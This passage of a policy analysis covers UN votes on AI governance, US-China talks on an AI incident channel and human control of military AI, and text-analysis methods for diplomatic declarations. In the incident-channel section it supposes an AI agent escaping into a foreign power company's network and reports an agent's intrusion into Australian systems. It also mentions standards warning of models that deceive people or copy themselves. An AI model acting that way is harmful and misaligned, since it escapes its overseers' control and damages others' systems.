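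Pakistan shared part of this suspicion, but its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Council that his government took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI. He added, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He feared that a few countries or companies would end up controlling access to the technology.

Whether he was right to worry depends on how governments slow AI development. If they only delay the training of the next and most powerful models, other countries can catch up while the leaders pause. If they restrict who may buy advanced chips or download a capable model, the countries that already have these things keep them, and Pakistan goes without. Requiring tests that only large companies can afford would also shut Pakistan out. A proposal to pace AI can contain both kinds of measure, so a government in Pakistan's position has good reason to ask for the details before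 it agrees.

Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI, but he wanted each state to choose its own controls. He said international dialogue should take place between governments and be based on consensus. Two months later, Russia put its own text on AI to a vote.

### The vote on a Russian draft

Russia submitted its draft resolution to the Second Committee, the Assembly's economic committee. According to its title, the draft would support the functioning of the Panel and the Dialogue. Four countries co-sponsored it (Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua), compared with more than 140 for China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building.

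The resolution has 13 paragraphs, in which member states would affirm the UN's central role in discussing AI, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). They would also declare that human rights must be protected throughout the life of an AI system, in wording close to that of the American-led resolution of 2024. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reported that the sponsors wanted to widen access for developing countries and prevent a few companies and states from monopolizing AI. The resolution mostly uses the inclusion frame, with a clause on rights.

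Like the Assembly's earlier resolutions on civilian AI, the draft covers only non-military AI. The exclusion suited Russia, whose UN ambassador has said he sees no reason for further limits on military AI. 72news.ru also carried a report that UN discussion of rules for AI weapons had slipped to 2028, though Guterres had wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

The committee approved the draft on 24 November by 79 votes to 57. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran, Qatar and China among the countries in favour.

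Sources give different numbers of abstentions. The Russian reports give 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, gives 47. It also gives 47 for a trade resolution, so someone may have copied one number into the other result. But 47 abstentions would bring the total to 183 delegations, the same number that voted on a dust storm resolution approved in the same batch. This makes 47 slightly more likely, although delegations come and go between votes. The UN secretariat's official list should settle the count, and last year's was dated 9 December.

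The reasons that delegations gave fall into two groups, one about how Russia had proceeded and one about the contents of the draft.

| Delegation | Vote | Reason given | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Against | The draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the talks | Procedural |
| Britain | Against | The draft did not have consensus | Procedural |
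| Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural, by their own account | Procedural |
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches | Substantive |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries had no secured resources for taking part in the second Dialogue | Substantive |
| Mexico | In favour | States should respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue | Procedural |
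| Cuba | Not reported | Developing countries need a real part in making AI and its rules | Substantive |

The separate process that the EU mentioned was most likely the coming review of the Global Digital Compact, in which the Assembly may decide the future of the Panel and the Dialogue. Russia denied that it was creating duplicate processes, but the procedural objection may still matter. If the Assembly adopts a text on the two bodies in 2026, the text's sponsors can quote it in the review as settled language, which would put governments that wanted a different outcome at a disadvantage.

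Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, did not believe the procedural explanation. According to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН*, he accused Western states of hiding behind various tricks to delay important decisions. CNews reported that Western states had particularly resisted sharing technology.

His account does not fit their record very well. European governments had accepted the Chinese resolution of 2024, with its passages on technology transfer and help for poorer countries, and they had voted for the Panel in February. Norway had just appealed to UN members to consider an international institution for AI, yet it voted against a text that affirmed the UN's role. It is hard to see why it would do so if it objected mainly to the draft's substance. A simpler explanation is that Norway and the EU objected to how Russia pursued the resolution, and probably to Russia as a sponsor,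 given the war in Ukraine. None of the reported explanations mentions the war, so the last part is a guess.

The same committee's vote on a related text a year earlier supports the idea that the sponsor matters. In November 2025 it approved a resolution on information technology for development by 174 votes to 2, with one abstention (United Nations, *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee*, 2025). The committee's vice-chair had submitted that text, and delegations have usually negotiated a committee officer's draft beforehand.

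The American vote is less informative than the European ones, because the United States would probably have voted against almost any text that gave the UN a central role in AI. It opposed several other development texts that day, including some unrelated to AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). It objected to the resolution on dust storms because the text referred to meetings in Tehran. The US said it rejected the AI draft because states should treat technologies equally, which may have been a reference to the open-source models that China, Russia and the other BRICS countries promote.

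Zambia's abstention should worry the sponsors more. Zambia had co-hosted China's capacity-building meeting in May, and the text's promise of a voice for developing countries was meant for governments like its own. It abstained because nobody had promised to pay for its delegates to attend the next Dialogue. The Group of 77 and China has more than 130 members, so even if every vote in favour had come from the bloc, about 50 of its members would still have withheld their support. The division was therefore not only between rich and poor countries.

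As of the latest reports, on 25 November, the committee had approved the draft, but it still needed a vote of the full Assembly in December to become a resolution. The same states sit in both bodies, so the draft will probably pass again by a similar margin unless Russia accepts amendments. In another Security Council debate in late November, Fu Cong repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, according to El Balad's *الصين*.

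## The United States and China, 2024 to 2026: bilateral talks on narrow risks

The United States and China disagree about who should govern AI, but since 2024 they have reached a few understandings about particular dangers, which they have kept short, vague and outside any international body. On 19 November 2026 their presidents met in Shenzhen, and each government afterwards spoke of keeping AI under human control. Five days later China voted for the Russian draft on the UN's role in AI, and the United States voted against it.

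### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. By their own accounts, the Americans wanted to discuss safety and complained that China was misusing AI, while the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their industry.

Two years later, Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, gave a harsher account of the Biden-era talks. He said in Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) that American technical experts had focused on safety while their Chinese counterparts focused on export controls, and that Beijing's "number-one priority" was catching up. This is only the American side's account, and a Chinese official could reply that losing access to advanced chips was itself the risk Beijing had come to discuss, which would mean that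 each delegation had come partly to discuss a danger the other was causing.

The two countries agreed on something much smaller six months later, when Biden met Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House reported that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to accept because neither government was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision, and the promise did not involve chips. It also did not cover software that detects incoming missiles or recommends a response, and it gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance.

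### Two offers to other countries

In July 2025, after Trump's return to office, the two governments published rival AI plans within three days of each other. Alongside the White House's action plan, Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, put more weight on open-source cooperation, help for poorer countries and the UN.

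At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. That autumn, Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session, according to Tanner and colleagues. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation, which will probably be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which places it mainly in the development frame.

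Twenty-nine is a small number compared with the more than 140 co-sponsors of China's 2024 resolution. Co-sponsoring a resolution is a smaller commitment than joining an organisation, and some governments may not have wanted to appear to choose a side. The project is also somewhat inconsistent with China's position that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Tanner and colleagues describe the project as an alternative institutional structure.

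The closest American equivalent is Pax Silica, the supply-chain declaration that India signed in February. Ten partners, including the EU, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at a meeting in Washington in June 2026, after which the declaration had 24 signatories. At the same meeting, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department has since offered funding for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports.

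Both programmes give other governments reasons to stay close to one of the two powers. But neither would help Washington or Beijing much if an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other.

### Three meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview, helped put AI on the agenda in Beijing. The model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had announced it in April but declined to release it publicly.

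On the flight home, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which guardrails he meant, he cited "the guardrails that we talk about all the time", Tech Times reported. A week later, he spoke to reporters mostly about Xi's admiration for American progress (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi*). The two governments signed nothing on guardrails (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

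Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said during the Beijing visit that the United States could hold such talks "because we are in the lead". This may have reassured Americans who feared that China would use a dialogue to catch up. But the lead is an odd basis for lasting talks, because the need to manage accidents would remain even if the United States lost it.

Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York just before the September summit. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the meeting the countries' first AI dialogue, but this overlooked the earlier talks in Geneva. On the day of the summit, Trump posted that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi then said at the White House that AI development must always remain under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human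 control' over AI* (2026).

Those two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a government can endorse human control as a principle and still oppose any limit on what its companies build. Ten days earlier, China's foreign ministry had also shown little enthusiasm for calls for a slowdown. Although limits on development were not up for negotiation, the two governments could still discuss what to do when something went wrong.

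The table sets out what each side reported about the three meetings.

| Meeting and subject | American account | Chinese account | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing: guardrails | Trump said the leaders discussed working together on them | Nothing specific | United States only |
| Washington: regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by" November | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in" November | Both |
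| Washington: incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" | Both |
| Washington: the name | Both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American choice | United States only |
| Washington: misuse | No matching promise | The leaders agreed to prevent misuse and abuse of AI jointly | China only |
| Shenzhen: guardrails | Trump announced "joint guardrails" without details | Not mentioned | United States only |
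| Shenzhen: military decisions | Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans must always be involved | Not mentioned, though Xi urged that AI always remain under human control | United States only |

Only the dialogue and the channel appear in both governments' accounts. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two descriptions, which use almost the same words, so diplomats had evidently agreed on a text. Most of the other claims come from interviews, briefings and social media.

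Only the Chinese side reports the promise on misuse, which foreign minister Wang Yi described in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The White House passage quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) does not include it, though American officials may have thought that the word "risks" covered it. China's account may still be accurate, but it would be hard to hold a government to a promise that it has not itself reported.

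### The incident channel

Journalists compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that Bessent said before the summit that the risks under discussion included uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors. These are promising subjects for talks between rivals because either country could be the victim of an attack that neither government ordered.

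Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans had proposed alerts about incidents that threatened national security. But the White House did not define an incident when it announced the channel. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Arab48 added that the White House had not named the agencies that would run the channel.

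Suppose an American company's agent escapes and enters a Chinese power company's network. For the channel to help, several things have to happen:

1. The American company notices and tells its government.
2. Officials in Washington decide that the event is serious enough to report.
3. They reach someone in Beijing who has the authority to act.
4. Beijing believes them.

Any of these steps could fail. The Australian public learned of the OpenAI agent's June intrusion only in September, although Australia and the United States are close allies. The last step may be the hardest, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call to say it was an accident. Washington would have to send evidence, such as the company's logs, but might not want to show Beijing how American models work.

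Even so, an early call could stop a government from treating an accident as an attack. Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it.

No public sign had emerged by late November that the channel was operating. On 10 November Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA, the American government's broadcaster, noted that he had not said whether it was operational.

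Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". China's participation would be notable because it stayed out of the Bletchley testing plan in 2023, but comparing methods is much less intrusive than having outsiders evaluate a country's models. Beijing does not seem to have confirmed this part of the agenda. It is also unclear whether a formal round took place in November as planned. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, does not mention one.

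### "Super intelligence" or "AI"

Trump brought the term "super intelligence", which he had promoted at the UN, to the September summit. The White House said both countries agreed to use it. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term, but China had not confirmed this, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*.

China kept writing "AI", politely declining the American term without telling Trump that he was wrong. Its foreign ministry said it attached importance to the American position and respected the choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that the technology was still advancing and that the parties could seek consensus as it evolved.

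The name "super intelligence" frames the technology in terms of its power, and Trump usually pairs it with a claim that America leads. If Beijing had adopted the term, it might have seemed to accept his description of the race. It would also have had to explain why its proposed organisation and its UN resolution referred to AI instead.

The timing suggests that the two sides did not need a shared name. On 21 September, after discussing the mechanism with his counterpart, Bessent was still calling the talks the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue". By the end of the week the Americans had changed the name, while the Chinese published the same arrangement under the old one. Each government could use its preferred word because each issued its own text, whereas a joint declaration would have forced them to choose one or print both.

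The ambiguity did little harm here because everyone knew that "SI" and "AI" referred to the same technology, and VOA told its readers that "SI" is commonly known as AI. It could matter more in an emergency. An official could take "SI" in the researchers' older sense and argue that a runaway agent of ordinary ability was not an "SI incident", so nobody had to report it. The two governments therefore need a shared definition of "incident" more than a shared name for the technology.

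### Human control of military decisions

On 19 November Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The exact words are uncertain because the article converts sums into yen and may be a translation back from Japanese. The next day Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that there would be "joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

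This was a change from September, when he had written that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. He announced it while technology outages at home were causing him political trouble. But in Shenzhen that week he had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His words "the two of us" suggest that he saw no conflict between the two positions, because he objects to international bodies having authority over American AI and an arrangement between two presidents creates no such body.

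Bessent supplied the only specific guardrail, in a television interview on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

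The three promises differ in scope. A drone that selects and attacks a target by itself would break the promise about "any military decisions", but the other two might allow it if a general had ordered the wider operation. The United States had voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons a year earlier, so the narrower versions are probably closer to American policy. In June, Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on such weapons within 90 days.

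The word "involved" is also vague. A commander who has thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved, but may not be deciding much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions must stay in human hands. He added that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their adversaries. A slow, careful human check would reduce that advantage, and presumably would do the same for American forces.

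The Shenzhen understanding is much broader than the nuclear one of 2024, but the evidence for it is weaker. VOA reported that neither side had included it in a written statement. Xi's published remarks on human control were about AI in general, and Xinhua presented them as a call by Xi, not an agreement between the two leaders. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how human control would work in practice.

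### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

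In the same week, Washington pursued both meanings of "security", seeking protection through the talks and advantage through the controls. Bessent saw no contradiction, saying that competition would not affect the military understanding and that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

Export controls had been China's main subject in the Biden-era talks, but this time it objected to new controls and still went ahead with the meeting. This is weak evidence against McGuire's view that Beijing wants AI talks mainly to obtain chips, because the understandings required very little of China and it had other reasons to keep relations calm, including a tariff truce that runs out in January 2027. American chips may also matter less to Beijing than they did. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips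 they can still buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own.

Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. On 25 November the National Committee on US-China Relations, in *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), still described that meeting as expected. Stan reported that the United States, the summit's host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any details of the "joint guardrails" are more likely to come from the two presidents than from the group's declaration.

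## What text analyses of statements and declarations show

Most governments mix several frames in one speech, so a reader looking for a particular frame can usually find a quotation to support it. Text analysis offers some protection against this because the researcher chooses a set of documents and a rule for sorting their words or sentences, and others can apply the same rule and check the result.

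Researchers have used text analysis to study UN speeches, national strategies and submissions to UN consultations, but few have applied it to the summit declarations. There seems to be no published text analysis of the Security Council's debates on AI. *The UN Security Council debates 1992-2023* (2019), a dataset of individual Council speeches, would cover at most the first of those debates.

### Counting words

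Word counts are the simplest method. The sentences "We must reduce the risks of AI" and "We refuse to be frightened by talk of risk" each add one to the count for "risk". A count can therefore show how much attention a government gives a subject, but not what the government thinks about it.

The Digital Watch Observatory found that 39 speeches in the UN's 2023 General Debate mentioned AI. Digital subjects as a whole made up only 2.51 percent of the text, so leaders spent little time on AI. In 2026, 128 delegations mentioned AI. Different people made the two counts, perhaps with different rules, but the rise is too large for that to explain much of it.

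The 39 speakers disagreed. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection of the relevant passages, places Israel and Britain among those who wanted serious global action and calls Malta completely dismissive, but a count of speakers treats all three alike. Readers can check such counts in the United Nations General Debate Corpus' *UN Speeches*, an archive of speeches since 1946 searchable by country, word and year.

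### The words of the four declarations

The New Delhi declaration is short enough to count by hand. The figures below use the English text published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, which has about 890 words without the headings and the list of endorsers. The counts include the singular and plural of each word but exclude related forms such as "secure" and "developmental".

The only published counts for the earlier summits seem to be in Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page on a personal website. The last three columns give his totals, which count "safe" as "safety" and "inclusion" as "inclusive".

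| Word | New Delhi, count | New Delhi, per 1,000 words | Bletchley documents | Seoul documents | Paris documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0 | 0 | 57 | 26 | 1 |
| Safety | 0 | 0 | 82 | 38 | 6 |
| Security | 2 | About 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Rights | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Inclusive | 0 | 0 | 14 | 3 | 7 |
| Development | 11 | About 12 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Voluntary | 10 | About 11 | No figure | No figure | No figure |

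A recount confirms that the New Delhi text contains "voluntary" ten times and "take note" six times. The endorsers used both hedges together in five of the six sentences that contain "take note".

"Development" is the most frequent of the seven words, but only five of its 11 uses fit the development frame. One refers to economic and social development, and four concern people's skills. Of the other six, two belong to the phrase "research and development" and four refer to making AI systems or online platforms. Counting every use as a sign of the frame would more than double the true figure.

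Sunil Abraham's totals for the earlier summits are harder to use. He pools several documents without giving their length, so readers cannot convert his figures to rates per 1,000 words. He counts 82 uses of "safe" or "safety" for Bletchley, which the Bletchley Declaration could hardly contain in its few pages, whereas his count of one "risk" for Paris matches the Paris Statement alone. He calculates that references to safety fell by 84.2 percent between Seoul and Paris, but some of that fall may reflect less text.

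Comparing two words within one column avoids the problem of length. "Safety" outnumbered "inclusive" by about six to one at Bletchley and 13 to one in Seoul, while in Paris "inclusive" was slightly ahead. The Seoul figure is odd because that summit had just made inclusivity an official aim. It is probably so high because his categories do not list "inclusivity", the form the Seoul leaders used. He also reports no words beginning with "open" in the New Delhi text, although it mentions "Open-source AI applications".

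The reported direction of change is probably right despite these faults, since people who simply read the texts reached a similar conclusion. CEPA's *AI Summitry* contrasts the repeated use of "risk" and "safety" in the Bletchley declaration with their absence from the New Delhi declaration. But nobody seems to have published comparable rates for the four declarations on their own.

A declaration's verbs can also show whether governments endorse a safety commitment or only note it, a difference that a count of the word "safety" misses. An article on the website of eTrade for all, a UN-led e-commerce initiative, observed that the Paris signatories merely "noted" earlier safety commitments but said countries "must" own their transition strategies.

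### Coding passages by hand

In hand coding, people read each passage and assign it to categories they have defined beforehand. A coder could file the sentence "Poor countries need laboratories that can test AI models" under safety, capacity-building or both, so researchers write instructions, called a codebook, for deciding such cases. They often have two people code the same passages separately, because frequent disagreement suggests that the categories are unclear.

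*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, a small study by Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan, covers 35 statements by ten African governments and the African Union, along with 14 AI strategies. They rated all 14 strategies high on development, but on safety they rated only Nigeria's and Morocco's high and six others low.

The study also divided safety into near-term harms, such as disinformation, and structural dangers, such as the concentration of power or advanced systems pursuing goals that harm people. The structural dangers were largely absent even from documents that discussed safety. Without this division, Nigeria and the organisers of the Bletchley summit might have appeared to have the same worries.

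Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground between the United States and China by hand-coding 44 government and company documents line by line in the original languages. They rated the overlap on each kind of risk as strong, moderate or weak. The overlap was at least moderate for every major category except privacy. It was strong on transparency towards users, because an American framework treats transparency as the basis of accountability and a Chinese standard requires developers to disclose certain information about their models.

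This is decent evidence that the two governments have dangers to discuss, but it has several limits. The researchers collected their documents in April 2024 and drew heavily on a Biden order that Trump later revoked. They used about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones. Two researchers rated each overlap independently and resolved disagreements by discussion, but the team did not calculate a formal measure of agreement. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own public.

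Governments that worry about the same danger may still regulate it differently, so a shared concern does not guarantee easy agreement on a rule. Siddiqui and colleagues cite Giardini and Fritz's earlier finding that the United States prohibits certain AI systems where China requires a licence.

Wasil and Durgin gathered quotations without coding a fixed set of documents. They searched for Chinese terms such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment", favoured senior speakers, and used a similar method for the United States. They call this method subjective. They found people in both countries who worried about AI systems escaping human control. A search for such people will naturally find some, so it cannot show how common the worry is.

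One of the Chinese sources analyzed, a national standard on the security of generative AI, shows why broad categories can mislead. It cautions providers about models that can deceive humans or copy themselves, and it also lists content that violates "core Socialist values" among the main security risks. A codebook with only one category for security would group a demand for censorship with a concern that Western safety researchers share.

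The largest hand-coded study of one government's diplomacy covers 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025. In *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) coded the speeches in Chinese and recorded which themes occurred together in the same passage. AI accounted for 322 of 8,451 coded segments, or 3.8 percent. AI's links with other themes were distributed as follows:

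| Theme | Share of all coded segments | Share of AI's links with other themes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 33 percent | 40 percent |
| Governance | 8 percent | 29 percent |
| Security | 23 percent | 13 percent |
| Hegemony and the West | 3 percent | 2 percent |

They conclude that China presents AI mainly as a matter of development. It does, but Chinese diplomats talk about development a great deal whatever the subject. Governance is more striking, because its share of AI's links is nearly four times its share in the speeches generally. Security is less prominent than usual. So when China raises AI at the UN, it seems to be talking largely about who should write the rules, which is closer to the inclusion frame than the headline figure suggests.

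The numbers warrant some caution because Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło give two totals for the hegemony category, 196 segments in the text and 232 in a table. They also describe China's vagueness as deliberate, but coding cannot show why speakers rarely mention surveillance or enforcement.

### Topic models and the UN consultations

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, such as "skills", "training" and "access", without using a codebook. It also estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. Researchers then name each group based on its words. They also choose the number of groups, and a different number can split one topic or merge two.

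The method works best on a large set of similar texts. Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017), in *What Drives the International Development Agenda?*, applied it to General Debate speeches from 1970 to 2016 to find out which development topics governments raised and what features of a country explained its choices. They treated the speeches as evidence of what states want, which is more reasonable for a long series than for one speech.

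There is much less text to analyse on AI. Iluobe and Selvan considered topic models but rejected them because their African documents were too few and too varied in length, language and type. Topic models would suit the four summit declarations even less.

*What to look out for in the Zero-Draft* (2024), by the internet research group DNSRF, used automated analysis on 177 submissions to the Global Digital Compact consultations. Human rights was the leading theme, and AI was among the top five. Priorities varied by region. African submissions stressed the digital gap, security and trust as well as rights, while North American ones were mostly about cooperation and governance.

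These results provide little evidence about states in particular, because governments and international organisations sent only about 21 percent of the submissions, while universities and civil society groups sent about 45 percent.

Participants also meant different things by "rights". *Why (Not) Talk About Human Rights?* (2025), a preprint, analysed 174 documents from the Compact negotiations using topic modelling, hand coding and network analysis. It found that many participants wrote more about economic, social and cultural rights than about civil and political ones. Economic and social rights include education, for example, so a document that often mentions rights may be closer to the development frame than to fears of surveillance.

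The form for the later Global Dialogue consultation asked participants to choose up to four priorities from a list, according to a copy in the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. If the ranking comes from this question, it reflects how often each group chose a subject, not how strongly anyone felt about it. A ministry could also choose both capacity-building and safety. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was a single option, so the choices don't distinguish fear of runaway models from fear of hackers. Participants' written explanations might, but no one seems to have published an analysis of them.

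### Comparing texts by similarity

Other methods measure how similar two documents are. The simplest compare how often each word appears in each document. More precise tools match whole sentences, and would find the sentence on "improper or malicious" AI that China's UN resolution took from the American one. But a high similarity score would not show that China had dropped the list of harms that followed that sentence in the American text.

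Three researchers at Japan's AI Safety Institute tried to compare meaning instead of wording. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, compared the British institute's research agenda with nine other policy documents, including Biden's order of 2023 and Trump's action plan of 2025. The procedure had four steps:

1. A language model extracted the activities that each document described.
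2. It sorted them into 15 categories, such as safety testing, inclusive access and international cooperation.
3. Five other models each summarised the two documents under every category and described the differences.
4. The same five models scored each category from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

Scores were comparatively high for safety science and international cooperation, and low for labelling AI-generated content, but they varied considerably by model. The scores from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma differed more than those from most pairs, and those from Nvidia's model often differed from the rest. These differences may not reflect the makers' nationality, since Google and Nvidia are both American.

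Three safety researchers also scored two of the nine comparisons. They mostly agreed with each other, but the models' scores differed from theirs by between one and two points on average, which is a large gap on a six-level scale. The researchers' agreement provides limited reassurance because they worked from the extracted activities and a machine-written comparison. None of them would have seen an activity that the first model had missed.

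The scale also gives a zero when one document has nothing in a category, the same score as when the two governments take opposite positions. A zero for privacy, for example, could mean that one government rejects privacy rules or that it dealt with them in another document.

### Coding with language models

Researchers can also use a language model to apply a codebook to far more text than a team of people could read. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) did this for speeches about AI and work from 33 parliaments. People refined the codebook over several rounds, and a Google model then coded each speech in its original language. The researchers withheld each speaker's party from the model so that it could not base its coding on the party label.

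They also had the model code the diagnosis (whether AI is a threat or an opportunity) separately from the response (such as regulation or training). This resembles Entman's distinction between defining a problem and recommending a remedy. Separate coding would suit an analysis of the summits, where governments often agreed on a danger but disagreed about what to do.

*Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) made the coding easier to check by having a model support its answers with quotations. For UN speeches before the Iraq war, the model answered a multiple-choice question about whether each country justified the war. For France, it quoted "force cannot be the sole response". Researchers could use the same method to identify whether a speech describes loss of control as a danger, and then look up the quotation. People would still need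 to check a sample, because a sensible quotation from one speech doesn't prove that the model applied the rule consistently to the others.

*Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (2024) is closer to AI diplomacy, since its researchers had a GPT model code passages from UN documents on AI. A short label can leave out a speaker's point. In 2019 the UN's deputy secretary-general asked whom AI was empowering and warned of unintended effects on the poor, but the model labelled the passage "Empowerment through AI". In its Global AI Governance Initiative, China asked suppliers of AI to respect other countries' sovereignty and laws. The model's label for that passage, "AI and Sovereignty", is accurate but doesn't show whether China was offering poorer countries protection from foreign suppliers or defending its own control at home.

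### From a text to a government's view

Some of these problems arise because governments write for particular audiences, and better software will not solve them. Iluobe and Selvan rated Ethiopia's AI strategy medium to high on safety but rated the country's speeches low. Both ratings may be right, because a strategy has room for a chapter on risk, whereas a prime minister giving a speech may mainly want to attract investors.

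Working in the original language helps with translation but does not remove every difficulty. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and diplomats do not always give enough context for someone coding their speeches to tell which they mean.

Declarations are weaker evidence of national views than speeches are, because the host usually writes the draft and everyone else decides whether to accept it. Israel and Iran endorsed the same New Delhi text, so any count of its wording gives them identical scores. Washington and Brussels also get identical scores, although they described the text in nearly opposite terms when they endorsed it. Researchers studying their views should code those separate statements.

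A missing word is especially hard to interpret, because the drafters may never have considered the subject or may have given it up in negotiations. Early drafts can help show which happened. The New Delhi drafts are not public, but the drafts of the UN resolution that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue are. Counting words across the UN drafts would show when each subject appeared or disappeared, but not who asked for the change.

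Wording can still help predict what a government will do. Before the Paris summit, Transformer's *Leaked* said that the draft statement's focus on "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability" raised serious questions about whether the Trump administration would sign, and in the end it did not.

Norway's vote in 2026 would have been harder to predict. An analyst who had read only the Finnish-Norwegian appeal and the Russian draft on the UN's role would probably have expected Norway to vote for the draft, but Norway voted against it.

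## Why common statements stay vague

Drafters of a common statement need wording that every party can sign. In AI declarations they find it in five main ways, often combining several in one sentence.

### How drafters lose precision

Consensus gives every party a veto, so the most reluctant government tends to decide how far a text goes. In 2025, for example, states reduced plans for a UN resolution on AI governance to consultations "to agree on common understandings". A government seldom has to use its veto openly, because drafters try to guess what it would refuse. Hosts have a particular reason to be cautious. Before the New Delhi summit, Ajey Lele predicted in The Wire that India would judge success more by the breadth of participation than by the declaration's legal force.

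A summit lists its endorsers as equals, but a host is much more likely to drop a word that the United States objects to than one that a small island state objects to. Koremenos (2014) quotes Cogan's argument that informal agreements adjust authority to differences in power that states cannot acknowledge formally.

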